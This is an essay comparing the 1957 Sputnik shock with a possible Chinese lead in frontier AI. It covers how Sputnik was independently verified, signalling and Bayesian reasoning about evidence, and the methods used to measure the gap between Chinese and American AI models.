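# A Chinese lead in frontier AI as a Sputnik-style shock

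## What a Sputnik moment in AI would mean

A Sputnik moment, or Sputnik-style trigger, is a sudden, public event that convinces a country that a rival has passed it and leads its government to reorganize. The name comes from the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Commentators used the term for Chinese AI in early 2025, after DeepSeek released a cheap model that performed close to the best American ones. American companies still build the strongest models. It is unclear what event could persuade Americans that this had changed, or whether China would need to be ahead for that to happen.

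### October 1957 and the following year

In July 1955 the United States and the Soviet Union both pledged to orbit a scientific satellite during the International Geophysical Year, an eighteen-month research program that began in July 1957. The United States worked publicly, while the Soviet Union kept its effort secret. When the large Soviet satellite fell behind schedule, the Soviet government ordered its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, to launch a much simpler one first. Sputnik 1 went up on October 4, 1957, and Sputnik 2, with a dog aboard, on November 3. The United States made its first attempt on December 6, in front of the world's press. The Vanguard rocket rose about four feet, fell back onto the pad and exploded, according to NASA's *65 Years Ago*. An Army team put the first American satellite, Explorer 1, into orbit on January 31, 1958.

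The U.S. government reorganized within a year of Sputnik's launch. It created the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) on February 7, 1958, a decision that DARPA's *The Sputnik surprise* traces directly to the launch. President Eisenhower asked Congress for a civilian space agency on April 2 and signed the National Aeronautics and Space Act on July 29, and NASA opened on October 1. On September 2, Eisenhower signed the National Defense Education Act, which DocsTeach's *Act of September 2, 1958 (National Defense and Educational Act of 1958)* links to a fear that poor science teaching had compromised the country's defense. The law, reproduced in Teaching Legal History's *National Defense Education Act of 1958*, authorized 1,000 fellowships in the first year and 1,500 in each of the next three.

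### The models and the companies that build them

The contest in AI centers on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Researchers compare them with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks on which each model receives a score. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine benchmarks into a single Intelligence Index, which gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general questions. In one coding test, a model changes a real software project and is graded on whether the project's maintainer would accept the change.

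An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run because its developer has released its trained parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. Most top American models are closed, so customers pay for access but don't get the parameters. Many Chinese developers release theirs, which lets people abroad examine the models directly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

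Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. It is an ordinary research technique, but its use across borders is now disputed. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese developers of distilling American models at industrial scale and described the practice as the core of those companies' strategy, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Kyle Chan had taken a milder view that April in testimony to a House committee, which the Brookings Institution published as *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026). He considered such campaigns serious but argued that distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and cannot fully explain Chinese progress. The disagreement bears on whether China could ever lead, since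 a developer that mostly copies a stronger model will find it hard to surpass that model.

Gul (2026) observed in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that the American frontier is largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. xAI, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia also build models. China has dozens of developers, including DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund's side project; Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models; and Z.ai, a spin-off from Tsinghua University. Large Chinese technology companies also compete, including Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok.

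In December 2026 the Americans are ahead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first of 74 models on the Intelligence Index with 65 points, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi Ruifeng (祁, 2026) reported in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why Are American Models Ahead Again?") that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is twelfth with 47. The gap looks smaller when measured in time. Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi's score on December 3 matched one an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier.

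### Three meanings of a Chinese lead

The most common meaning is that a Chinese developer has the best model. This is the hardest kind of lead for China to gain, because computing power is expensive and US export controls restrict the supply of advanced chips. Chan told the committee that Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. China may do better with specialized models. ByteDance's video generator, Seedance, is among the strongest in the world. Gul suspects that no single Chinese company will ever beat the American leaders on every measure, though different companies might each beat them on some.

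China could also lead in the use of AI by adopting good-enough models more widely in its factories, hospitals, offices and armed forces. The government's "AI Plus" initiative aims to bring AI into manufacturing, health care, scientific research and public services, and Chan describes this, rather than human-level general intelligence, as the goal of Chinese policymakers. The robot maker Unitree said it built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and two Chinese carmakers are trying out humanoids on their assembly lines.

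The United States still has strengths in physical AI. Chan himself credits Waymo and Tesla with leading the world in autonomous driving. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can already do most of the basic tasks in a preview test of how well language models plan and act in the physical world. China's advantage is in producing the machines. Chinese military and security agencies have long sought AI for both defense and attack, but outsiders can't count an army's software the way they count downloads or robots, so a military lead could last for some time before anyone abroad noticed it.

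The remaining possibility is that a Chinese group might get further with a different technical approach. American companies have bet on scaling, because models tend to improve as their size, training data and computing power grow. Much of what Chinese developers have achieved is more modest than a new approach. They have made the existing one cheaper, for instance with "mixture-of-experts" designs, which run only part of a model for each piece of text. Malik (2025), in *DeepSeek and the Not-So-Sputnik Moment*, judged that DeepSeek's model was technically no advance on existing language models and that its real effect was on the economics of AI. Such savings help a follower keep up, but they would amount to a lead only if they let a Chinese developer do something that richer American companies could not.

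### Roberts's argument

In *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, published in early 2025 by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, associate fellow Huw Roberts defines a genuine Sputnik moment as one in which a rival surpasses American capabilities. By that standard, DeepSeek did not produce one.

DeepSeek had trained its V3 model for $5.6 million, against an estimated $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o, although the full cost, including hardware, staff and experiments, was much higher. Investors had reasons to worry, because competitive models now seemed to need less computing power and American companies faced tougher rivals than the market had assumed. Neither development put China ahead. DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia chips obtained before US export controls covered them in October 2023, so the controls may not yet have had their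 full effect, and its founder named access to chips as the company's biggest challenge. Western companies already knew many of DeepSeek's techniques and, because it had released its models openly, could build on its improvements with more computing power. Roberts concluded that China would need breakthroughs in domestic chipmaking to compete on equal terms and was unlikely to surpass the United States in the medium term, "if the scaling paradigm holds".

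Roberts then describes two routes to a real Sputnik moment, neither of which relies on scaling. The first is practical application. While American companies spent heavily on pushing the frontier, Chinese companies competed in a "hundred model war" to cut costs and sell products, and in Roberts's view China was already ahead in robot installations, smart cities and the use of generative AI in business. If cheap, capable models spread further through the Chinese economy, large productivity gaps could open up. The second is a rapid advance in a different type of AI. Leading Chinese scientists, with national and municipal support, are exploring alternatives such as brain-inspired AI. Roberts points out that scaling was not always the dominant approach and that the methods these scientists are exploring were behind earlier successes such as DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo. He also saw signs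 that parts of the scaling approach might be plateauing.

Nearly two years later, the forecast about models has held up well. 祁 attributes the renewed American lead partly to tighter limits on chips and on computing power overseas, which is roughly what Roberts expected. A plateau now looks less likely. 祁 cites an uncertain estimate by METR, an independent evaluation group, that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, probably because the company now uses AI heavily in its own research. If progress on the American path is speeding up, an alternative has to improve even faster to overtake it.

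The second route is also in some tension with the case against DeepSeek. If American companies could absorb DeepSeek's techniques because DeepSeek published them, they could presumably absorb a published brain-inspired method too, and run it on more computing power. A new approach would give China a lasting lead only if its developers kept the method secret or if it depended on something Americans could not quickly acquire. Even without a lasting lead, a single public demonstration might be enough to cause a shock.

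### Why a lead in application would lack the suddenness of 1957

Roberts concedes that the first route would bring a "slow realisation" among American policymakers and companies that they had chosen the wrong path. This fits awkwardly with the name, because Sputnik was a single event. Lyndon Johnson, then Senate majority leader, could recall what the sky had looked like on the night of the launch. Washington would learn of a Chinese lead in application from statistics published at different times and open to different readings. A large number of Chinese robots may reflect the size of Chinese manufacturing, and wide use of Chinese models may reflect their price. Defenders of existing American policy could cite other figures, such as revenue, where American AI companies do far better.

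Something like this has already happened on a small scale. By April 2026, Chinese models had passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and Alibaba's Qwen had overtaken Meta's Llama, once the industry standard. Chan reported this to Congress at a hearing entitled "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge" and suggested that policymakers might consider financial or other incentives for American open models. That proposal is sensible, but it is a much smaller step than the founding of NASA after Sputnik.

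A lead that builds slowly can still become visible suddenly. Gul recounts how a realistic clip of Brad Pitt fighting Tom Cruise, generated by ByteDance's Seedance model, went viral in 2026. Film studios threatened legal action, US senators called for the model to be shut down, and ByteDance paused its worldwide release. The reaction was quick, but it concerned one product and did not spread into a general belief that China had passed the United States. Gul argues that having so many capable developers gives China more ways to surprise its rivals. If so, a lead in applying AI might matter mainly because it produces events that could trigger a Sputnik moment, and less as a trigger itself.

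### The trigger and the lead

A lead in what a country can do is separate from a trigger, the event that changes what people believe about that lead. The two were already separate in 1957. Eisenhower called a meeting of defense and scientific officials almost immediately after the launch. According to DocsTeach, their concern came from growing competition with the Soviet Union in high technology, not from any great Soviet scientific advance. Informed people knew that both countries were working on satellites, and Sputnik 1 carried no scientific instruments. The Soviet lead lasted 119 days, measured between the two countries' first satellites.

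The Soviet Union did have an advantage in lifting power, since Sputnik 2 weighed 1,120 pounds and Explorer 1 only 30. But the United States created the new agencies at least as much because of what Americans inferred from the launches as because of that advantage. In DARPA's account, Johnson remembered a "profound shock" at realizing that another nation might achieve technological superiority over the United States. NASA describes Soviet superiority in missiles as "implied" and the missile gap as "perceived."

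A Chinese model can cause alarm without being in the lead. DeepSeek's R1 did so on its release, when by Raschka's measure it was 130 days behind the best public American systems. Malik argued that a team at an American university would have won praise for the same work without the global tumult, and that fear of the model's Chinese origins was behind the panic.

A Chinese lead can also exist without triggering a shock. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached a given score earlier with models they kept private. If a Chinese developer held back its best system, it could be ahead of everyone while still ranking twelfth publicly, and nobody in Washington would have a reason to act.

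Roberts defines a Sputnik moment by the lead itself, as a rival surpassing American capabilities. By that definition, DeepSeek was a false alarm and there is little more to ask about it. If a Sputnik moment is instead a change of belief, it matters a good deal whether American officials changed their minds in early 2025 and whether they built anything as a result.

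## Why Sputnik could not be denied

Korolev's engineers built the R-7 rocket as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In August 1957 the Soviet state news agency TASS reported a successful test, and many people in the West doubted it. In October TASS reported a satellite, which an R-7 had put into orbit, and anyone with a suitable radio could soon confirm it. People outside the Soviet Union could check the satellite more easily than the missile test, which explains the difference in reaction better than the stakes do, since the missile was the more dangerous of the two.

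### The missile claim of August 1957

TASS's *Announcement of Soviet ICBM Test* (1957) said that a rocket had flown higher than any before it, crossed a huge distance in a short time and landed in the intended region. TASS concluded that missiles could now reach any part of the globe. The announcement gave no date, range, launch site or target, and much of it blamed the Western powers for the failure of disarmament talks. The wire report *Russia Claims New Weapon* pointed out that those talks were about to resume in London. Readers abroad had no details to check and could see an obvious motive for exaggeration.

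The historian Asif Siddiqi writes in *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year* that the American public and press mostly ignored the Soviet claim of a successful missile test, and that those who discussed it did so to dismiss it. Wilber Brucker, the US Secretary of the Army, called the rocket a research vehicle, a long way from an operational weapon, and wanted intelligence agencies to check the announcement, according to The Press' *Spectacular Success* (1957). But German scientists whom the Soviet Union had forced to work on its missiles after the war had no doubt that the test had succeeded, according to *German Report On Russia's Missile*.

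American intelligence had more evidence than the public did, since U-2 spy planes had found missile activity at Tyuratam, a new site in Soviet Central Asia. *Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017) recounts that the CIA's deputy director still could neither confirm nor deny the Soviet claim when a congressional subcommittee asked about it. On September 12 the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told the National Security Council that a test range 3,500 nautical miles long certainly existed. But analysts had not found some of the activity they would have expected around an ICBM firing, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting.

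Six days later, the CIA's *Evaluation of Evidence Concerning Soviet ICBM Flight Tests* (1957) concluded that the Soviet Union had probably flown two ICBMs, on August 21 and September 7. Analysts could judge the missiles' range and accuracy only from the length of the test range and the Soviet statements. They found TASS credible partly because its earlier statements of this type had generally rested on "actual performance or assured capability". The best-informed foreigners therefore needed about three weeks to reach even a tentative conclusion, and they kept their reasons secret.

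The claim was mostly true. Siddiqi's longer account, *Sputnik remembered* in The Space Review, describes three failed attempts between May and July before the August missile flew 6,500 kilometers to the Kamchatka peninsula. But its warhead container broke up about 10 kilometers above the target, and the same thing happened in September. TASS had nevertheless announced that the tests fully confirmed the design. An American who insisted that the Soviet Union could not yet hit an American city with this missile would have been right, though probably by luck.

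That failure helped get the satellite launched. Engineers needed weeks or months to find out why the containers were breaking up, and Korolev argued that they could meanwhile keep flying R-7s and collect data on everything else. The military let him put a satellite where the warhead would have gone, so the October flight tested almost every part of the weapon except the container.

### What outsiders could check in October

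The October announcement contained many details that people could check. TASS's *Sputnik Launch* (1957) gave the satellite's diameter (58 centimeters), weight (83.6 kilograms), speed (about 8,000 meters per second) and two radio frequencies (20.005 and 40.002 megahertz). TASS told readers that they could follow the satellite with binoculars and that ham operators could hear it. The tone was otherwise subdued, and *Pravda*'s main headline that morning was about preparing for winter.

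The first evidence of Sputnik was its radio signals, which listeners outside the Soviet Union could pick up for themselves. George Sponsler, an American science officer posted to London, wrote in *Sputniks over Britain* (1958) that the BBC's listening station at Tatsfield, south of London, recorded the beeps at 00:15 GMT on October 5, almost as the news of the launch broke. In the United States, RCA Communications reported the first reception. By October 6 the Naval Research Laboratory had tuned six of the ten stations in its Minitrack network to the Soviet frequency, according to *IGY Bulletin Number 5 November 1957* (2021). It had built the network to follow American satellites on another frequency. Sputnik's transmitters had a power of only one watt, but amateurs could easily pick up the signals. A photograph in *Sputnik 1, Earth's First Artificial Satellite in Photos* shows a couple in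 Elm Grove, Wisconsin, listening on a ham radio.

The Doppler shift of Sputnik's radio signal ruled out a transmitter on the ground or in an aircraft. A signal's frequency rises as its source approaches and falls as it recedes. The largest possible shift is the transmitted frequency times the speed of the source, divided by the speed of light. For a 20-megahertz signal, an object moving at 8,000 meters per second would produce a shift of about 530 hertz, while an airliner moving at 250 meters per second would produce about 17 hertz. At the Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland, two scientists recorded whole passes from horizon to horizon and based their analysis on the total change in frequency, according to Guier in *Genesis of Satellite Navigation*.

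The orbit itself took a little longer. Martin Ryle, who directed the radio astronomy laboratory at Cambridge, decided with his colleagues on the Saturday morning after the launch to improvise an antenna. They had rough readings before midnight and by Sunday evening were measuring accurately in two independent ways. One used a pair of aerials set four wavelengths apart on an east-west line. The combined signal dropped to zero whenever the satellite crossed certain curves in the sky, and the times of those zeros fitted only one track at one height. The other used the Doppler shift. The closer a satellite passes, the more abruptly its frequency falls, so the slope of the fall gives the distance at closest approach:

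r = f v² / (c m)

Here f is the transmitted frequency, v the satellite's speed, c the speed of light and m the slope in hertz per second. The Earth's rotation moves the observer to a new position under the orbit between passes, and distances from three successive passes are enough to determine the orbit.

Without help from Moscow, Ryle found that the orbit was tilted about 65 degrees to the equator and ranged from 170 to 990 kilometers up. Around October 10 the satellite took 96 minutes 2 seconds to circle the Earth, and this period was shortening by 1.85 seconds a day. Soviet specialists had calculated a tilt of 65.1 degrees, heights of 228 to 947 kilometers and a period of 96 minutes 10.2 seconds on the night of the launch. The heights differ by tens of kilometers, but the periods agree to within a few seconds after allowing for the daily shortening. The *Manchester Guardian* printed Ryle's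 results on October 18.

Observers could also predict when Sputnik would return, about every hour and a half, and check whether it did, which is impossible with a single flash or explosion. Korolev himself refused to celebrate until the satellite had gone once around the Earth, because when a tracking station in Kamchatka first picked up the signal, it might still have been falling towards the Pacific.

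For most people, seeing Sputnik mattered more than its orbital elements, although what they saw was usually its rocket. The satellite was too small to see easily, and nearly all the confirmed sightings were of the last part of the rocket, which was 28 meters long and had gone into orbit with it, according to Molczan (2013), in *Motion Picture of Sputnik 1 Rocket from Baltimore on October 12, 1957*. Three scientists in Fairbanks, Alaska, watched it for five minutes on October 6 while they could hear Sputnik's signal, but the object was brighter than Jupiter and seemed much too bright for such a small sphere. On October 12 a team in Baltimore filmed the rocket, and television stations showed the film that afternoon. Lay witnesses also made mistakes. The New York *Daily News* reported a sighting in Ohio right after the launch, but by Molczan's account the astronomers coordinating the search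 had worked out that nothing would be visible from the US mainland for several days.

Sputnik's weight was the figure that frightened people, and it was the hardest to verify because foreigners could not weigh the satellite. Korolev had told his government that the planned American satellite would weigh about 10 kilograms. Sputnik was roughly eight times as heavy, and a heavy satellite needs a powerful rocket. From October 11, radar operators at Jodrell Bank, near Manchester, obtained echoes from the objects in orbit, and Sponsler thought the strength of the echoes supported the sizes the Soviet Union had announced. The bulk of the spent rocket also supported the Soviet account. The announced weight was consistent with the other evidence, but the Soviet Union remained the only source for it.

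By the Soviet account, Sputnik 2 was about six times as heavy as the first satellite. The Soviet leadership had not planned a propaganda campaign in advance. Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* attributes the decision to go ahead with the second satellite to the American press's outcry over the first. A second success within a month made luck an unlikely explanation. Vanguard's public failure in December made it much harder to argue that the United States could launch a satellite whenever it liked. That argument had some truth, though. Siddiqi judges that the United States could have had a satellite up by early 1957 without the institutional and political obstacles.

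Sputnik was genuine, but the Soviet Union also controlled which evidence reached foreigners. Its launch commission planned to announce the satellite only after one full orbit, so a failure would have stayed secret, like the missile failures of that summer. The orbit's tilt took Sputnik over almost every inhabited part of the world. The first American satellites stayed within about 35 degrees of the equator, and British observers could hardly detect them.

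### What the satellite proved about the missile

Putting a satellite into orbit requires a powerful rocket with reasonably good guidance, and after October 4 nobody could deny that the Soviet Union had one. A weapon also needs a warhead that survives the return through the atmosphere, and launching a satellite did not show that the Soviets had that. Time magazine reported that a Soviet lead in ICBMs was "far from an established fact". It quoted the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, who said that 560 miles was only the distance from Bonn to Vienna. Adenauer underestimated the rocket, since reaching orbit takes more speed than crossing an ocean, but he had a point about the weapon. The rocket, the R-7, did not enter service as a missile until January 1960, according to the Presidential Library's *The first soviet intercontinental ballistic rocket R-7 launched*.

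Even Sputnik's impressive weight had a less flattering explanation. A space writer interviewed for The Moscow Times' *Space Race Started With a Cosmic Blunder* (2017) said the R-7 was so large because Soviet engineers could not make warheads as small as the American ones and needed a bigger rocket to carry them. The rocket's power was therefore partly a result of the Soviet Union being behind in warhead design. Observers in 1957 could not dispute that power, but many drew a questionable conclusion from it.

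### Signals, indices and costs

The political scientist Robert Jervis described this difference in terms of signals and indices in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). A signal is a statement or action whose meaning rests on convention, so an honest government and a deceiver can send it equally easily. An index is evidence that observers believe because they think it is tied to the capability or intention itself. The profile *Robert Jervis* contrasts signals sent "on the cheap" with indices, which take too many resources or are too integral to the actor to fake.

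The August announcement was a signal, because the Soviet Union could have published the same words without a working missile. The satellite was an index of rocket power, because only a country with a powerful rocket could have put it in orbit. The October announcement was also a signal, but it was useful mainly for telling people where to look for the satellite. Jervis did not think indices were foolproof. Their value depends on the observer's theory of what the index shows, and that theory can be wrong, as it was for those who took a heavy satellite to mean superior weapons. A government that knows the theory can also exploit it.

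Economists and political scientists have a related idea, the costly signal. Suppose a government gains a benefit if others believe it is strong. A display of strength is informative if it costs a strong government less than that benefit but a weak government more, because then only a strong government will find it worth making. In a 1997 article on how governments communicate their interests, James Fearon distinguished two kinds of costly signal. A government can sink costs, for instance by mobilizing troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. It can also tie its hands, for instance by making a public commitment that its citizens will punish it for breaking.

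Fearon was writing about intentions, so his idea needs some care when applied to capabilities. Heavy spending shows that a government wants something badly, but not that the thing works, as the expensive Vanguard program demonstrated. Sputnik was persuasive because a country without a suitable rocket could not have orbited a satellite at any price. An index of this kind is a costly signal that is effectively impossible to fake.

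Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, argues that private threats can convey information even when making them requires no sacrifice, because a threat may sour the wider relationship and a government that cares little about the issue will not want to risk that. His argument concerns resolve, and it is hard to see how it would apply to a boast about a rocket. A better example of words alone being informative is the CIA's reasoning in September 1957, when its analysts gave TASS's claim some weight because of its record. That record mattered to specialists who had followed it, but it did not sway the newspaper readers who had dismissed the claim in August.

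### Six conditions

The two announcements suggest six conditions an event must meet for a country to accept it as proof that a rival is ahead. The table lists the conditions and shows how well each announcement met them.

| Condition | Missile claim, August | Satellite, October |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptible to laypeople | No, only a printed statement | Yes, by radio, by eye and on television |
| Checkable by the target with its own means | Partly, through secret intelligence | Yes, by radio, radar and telescope |
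| Hard to fake | No | Yes for the orbit, less so for the weight |
| Plainly the rival's own work | Disputed | Largely, since there was no earlier satellite to copy |
| Contrary to expectation | Somewhat, but easy to dismiss | Yes for the public, no for the government |
| Tied to military power | Yes, directly | Yes, through the rocket |

The first two conditions are separate because different people meet them. A family in Wisconsin could hear the beep, but computing the orbit took an expert such as Ryle, whose figures alone would not have alarmed many families. In 1957 the experts and the public were following the same object, so the experts confirmed what people had already heard or seen.

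It matters whether the achievement is the rival's own, because a copy suggests that the rival is following. Ryan and Keeley attribute the early date of the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, partly to secrets stolen from Los Alamos. The German scientists who vouched for the missile in August also took much of the credit away from its makers, claiming that the Russians had used a captured German plan "like a Bible". The satellite was harder to dismiss as a copy because, although both countries had learned from German rocketry, nobody had orbited a satellite before. Being first is therefore fairly good evidence of independent ability, and much stronger evidence than coming second with something similar.

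American intelligence estimated in March 1957 that the Soviet Union could orbit a satellite that year, and CIA officials had been warning since 1954 about the prestige at stake. Soviet scientists were fairly open about their plans. In June, the Soviet magazine *Radio* told amateurs that a launch was coming and which frequencies to listen to, and the Royal Society in London had the article translated. Sponsler concluded that nobody should have been surprised, but that almost nobody had taken the notices seriously. The satellite shocked people who could have known it was coming but had not believed it, which suggests that warnings do little to lessen the shock of a demonstration.

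The military connection made Sputnik urgent. Eisenhower's staff secretary later recalled that the satellite mattered to the president mainly for what it revealed about long-range missiles. If the Soviet Union had launched it on a rocket with no military use, Americans might have admired it and gone on with their plans.

These conditions come from one episode, and they aren't equally important. An event that could be faked or can't be checked gives skeptics a reason not to believe it. An event without military importance may convince everyone and still prompt no response. Surprise probably affects the size of the reaction more than whether people accept the facts.

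### How far evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to reason about the strength of such evidence. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

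Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a rival leads, which is odds of 1 to 19. The rival then announces a breakthrough. If a leading rival would make such an announcement 80% of the time, and a trailing one 30% of the time because boasting is easy, the likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.30, or about 2.7. The announcement therefore raises the odds to about 0.14, a probability of about 12%.

Suppose instead that the rival does something very difficult in public. A rival that was ahead might do this only 50% of the time, since it may prefer to keep quiet, but a rival that was behind would manage it 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is now 50, which raises the odds to about 2.6, or a probability of about 72%. These inputs are invented, and nobody has measured the corresponding figures for 1957 or for AI.

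The second piece of evidence was less likely than the first to appear if the rival led, but it shifted belief in that lead much further because a rival that was behind had only a 1% chance of producing it. When judging a claimed breakthrough, it is therefore more useful to ask how often a country that was behind could produce the same thing than whether a leading country would.

Weak evidence can add up, and three independent items like the first one would together raise the 5% to about 50%. But three TASS statements about the same missile are not independent, because one decision to exaggerate would produce all of them. Repeating strong evidence can also add little. Once the BBC, the Navy and Ryle had all detected the satellite, nobody disputed that it existed. Another recording of the beep only added to that proof and did not make it more likely that the Soviet Union led in missiles.

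Prior beliefs matter as well. Someone who began at 0.1% would reach only about 5% after the stronger evidence and might reasonably wait for more. An intelligence officer who already knew that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite learned little about its capabilities from the launch, and for that officer the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

People will also disagree about the likelihoods themselves. In his work on misperception, Jervis argued that the more ambiguous the data, the more an observer's existing theory shapes how he reads them. The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo adds that perceptual biases and organizational interests affect which indicators people find credible, so leaders and their intelligence agencies may look at different evidence. A strong Chinese AI model leaves much more room for disagreement about whether China leads than Sputnik left about whether a satellite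 was in orbit. Someone who thinks that Chinese developers mainly distill American models will expect strong Chinese models whether or not China leads, so they will have little reason to change their mind when one appears.

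## How the gap between Chinese and American models is measured

Nobody can measure an AI model's ability as precisely as Ryle's team timed Sputnik's orbit. After Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 estimated in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that the model was about six weeks behind the best American models by one method and about five months behind by another. By a third method, Chinese developers would need eleven months to match the strongest American model.

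All estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models start from test results. Analysts combine the results into one score per model, then find when an American model first reached the score a Chinese model has now. Which tests they choose, how they combine the results and how they determine the dates can each change the estimated gap by weeks or months.

### Combining test results into one score

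The simplest method is a weighted average:

index = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Each s is a model's score on one benchmark, and each w is the weight the index's designers give that benchmark. The weights add up to 1. The Intelligence Index is an average of this kind. In July Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Kimi K3 a score of 57 on the index, which put it third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

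Which model ranks higher can depend on how much weight each benchmark gets. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives four results for Moonshot's October model and for Claude Opus 5.5. Kimi leads on two tests of office work, by 73% to 70% in automating business software and by 31% to 26% in reasoning about documents. Opus leads by 61% to 52% on a set of expert-level questions and by 32% to 25% in physics. If all four tests count equally, Opus has the higher average, 47.25% to 45.25%. If the two office tests count double, the models tie at 47.5%, and if they count triple, Kimi leads.

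How an index should weight its tests depends on what the index is for. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of Artificial Analysis' index in July, so it measured everyday usefulness more than general ability. That suits a company choosing a model better than a government trying to judge whether China has caught up.

Arena, a website for comparing models, uses blind votes. A visitor sees two answers to the same request without knowing which models wrote them, and picks the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. On the usual chess scale, a model rated D points above another should win this share of the votes between them:

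share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Kimi K3 debuted at the top of Arena's ranking for front-end code, which produces the visible part of a website. It had 1,679 points, against 1,631 for Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Chinese technology blogger 老编聊科技 (2026), in *Kimi K3实测* ("Kimi K3 Tested"). A 48-point lead implies that voters would prefer Kimi's page to Fable's about 57% of the time. This was a real win, but on a narrow task, and it is little evidence of how the models compare in science or cyber defense.

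Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the best American model's Arena rating 2.7% above that of the best Chinese one. For a model rated about 1,500, that is a lead of roughly 40 points, or 56% of the votes between the two models. But the starting point of the rating scale is arbitrary. If Arena had set every rating 1,000 points higher, the same 40 points would be a lead of 1.6%. The percentage therefore can't be used to work out how many months separate the two countries.

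### Ability, difficulty and slope

A weighted average ignores how hard each test is. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and intelligence tests, estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. The probability that a model succeeds is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − δ)))

where θ is the model's ability, δ the difficulty of the task and a the slope. When ability equals difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. The slope determines how quickly success becomes more likely as ability rises. If a model's ability is 5 points above the difficulty, for instance, a slope of 0.1 gives a 62% chance of success and a slope of 0.2 gives 73%. Analysts choose the values that best reproduce all the observed results, so every model doesn't need to take every test.

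Epoch AI applies the formula to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A benchmark's difficulty is the ability at which a model would score 50% on it. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It publishes a model's score only if it has results from at least four benchmarks. A benchmark on which most models score near 0% or 100% has little influence, because it barely separates them. Epoch refits the whole index when new results arrive, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has tested it again.

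The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests American and foreign models for the Commerce Department. It applies a simpler version of the formula to individual tasks, with the same slope for every task. It reports ability in points, and as in chess ratings, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a 200-point lead multiplies them by about 3.16. If the stronger model solves half of a set of equally hard tasks, a model 200 points behind solves about 24% of them.

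In April 2026 CAISI rated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's. The raw results look closer, with GPT-5.5 solving 71% of CAISI's cyber challenges and DeepSeek 32%, an odds ratio of about 5. The two ratios are compatible because a benchmark includes easy tasks that both models solve and hard ones that neither can, which narrows the measured gap.

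### Turning points into months

Most published estimates of the gap are backward-looking, meaning they measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current ability. A forward-looking estimate is a forecast of how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current ability. The two would be equal only if both sides improved at the same steady rate.

Even measuring the backward-looking gap requires a choice, because companies release models at intervals and two models rarely have the same score. An analyst can date the gap from the American model that scored just above the Chinese one, which makes the gap look shorter, or from the one just below, which makes it look longer. Analysts can also fit a trend line to each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. scaling01 prefers trend lines but concedes that they hide sudden changes of pace, which could understate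 the progress of a Chinese model that really has broken from the trend.

Dividing the gap in points by the average rate of progress gives an unreliable estimate of the gap in months. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points since January. At 14 points a year, that would be about seven months, but Epoch AI's own figure was four. The gap in months measures how long ago the leaders had the scores that the followers have now, so when a leader jumps ahead, the gap in points grows immediately but the gap in months does not.

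Because progress is uneven, a small error in a model's score can also change the measured gap by months. On Epoch's index, GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025, and GPT-5.1 was no better in mid-November. Five days later Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, which put it five months behind Gemini. If it had scored 1.6 points lower, it would have matched GPT-5 and been more than eight months behind. That difference is within Epoch's margin of error for Kimi K2.6, which ran from 148.4 to 159.3.

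### Kimi K3 by several methods

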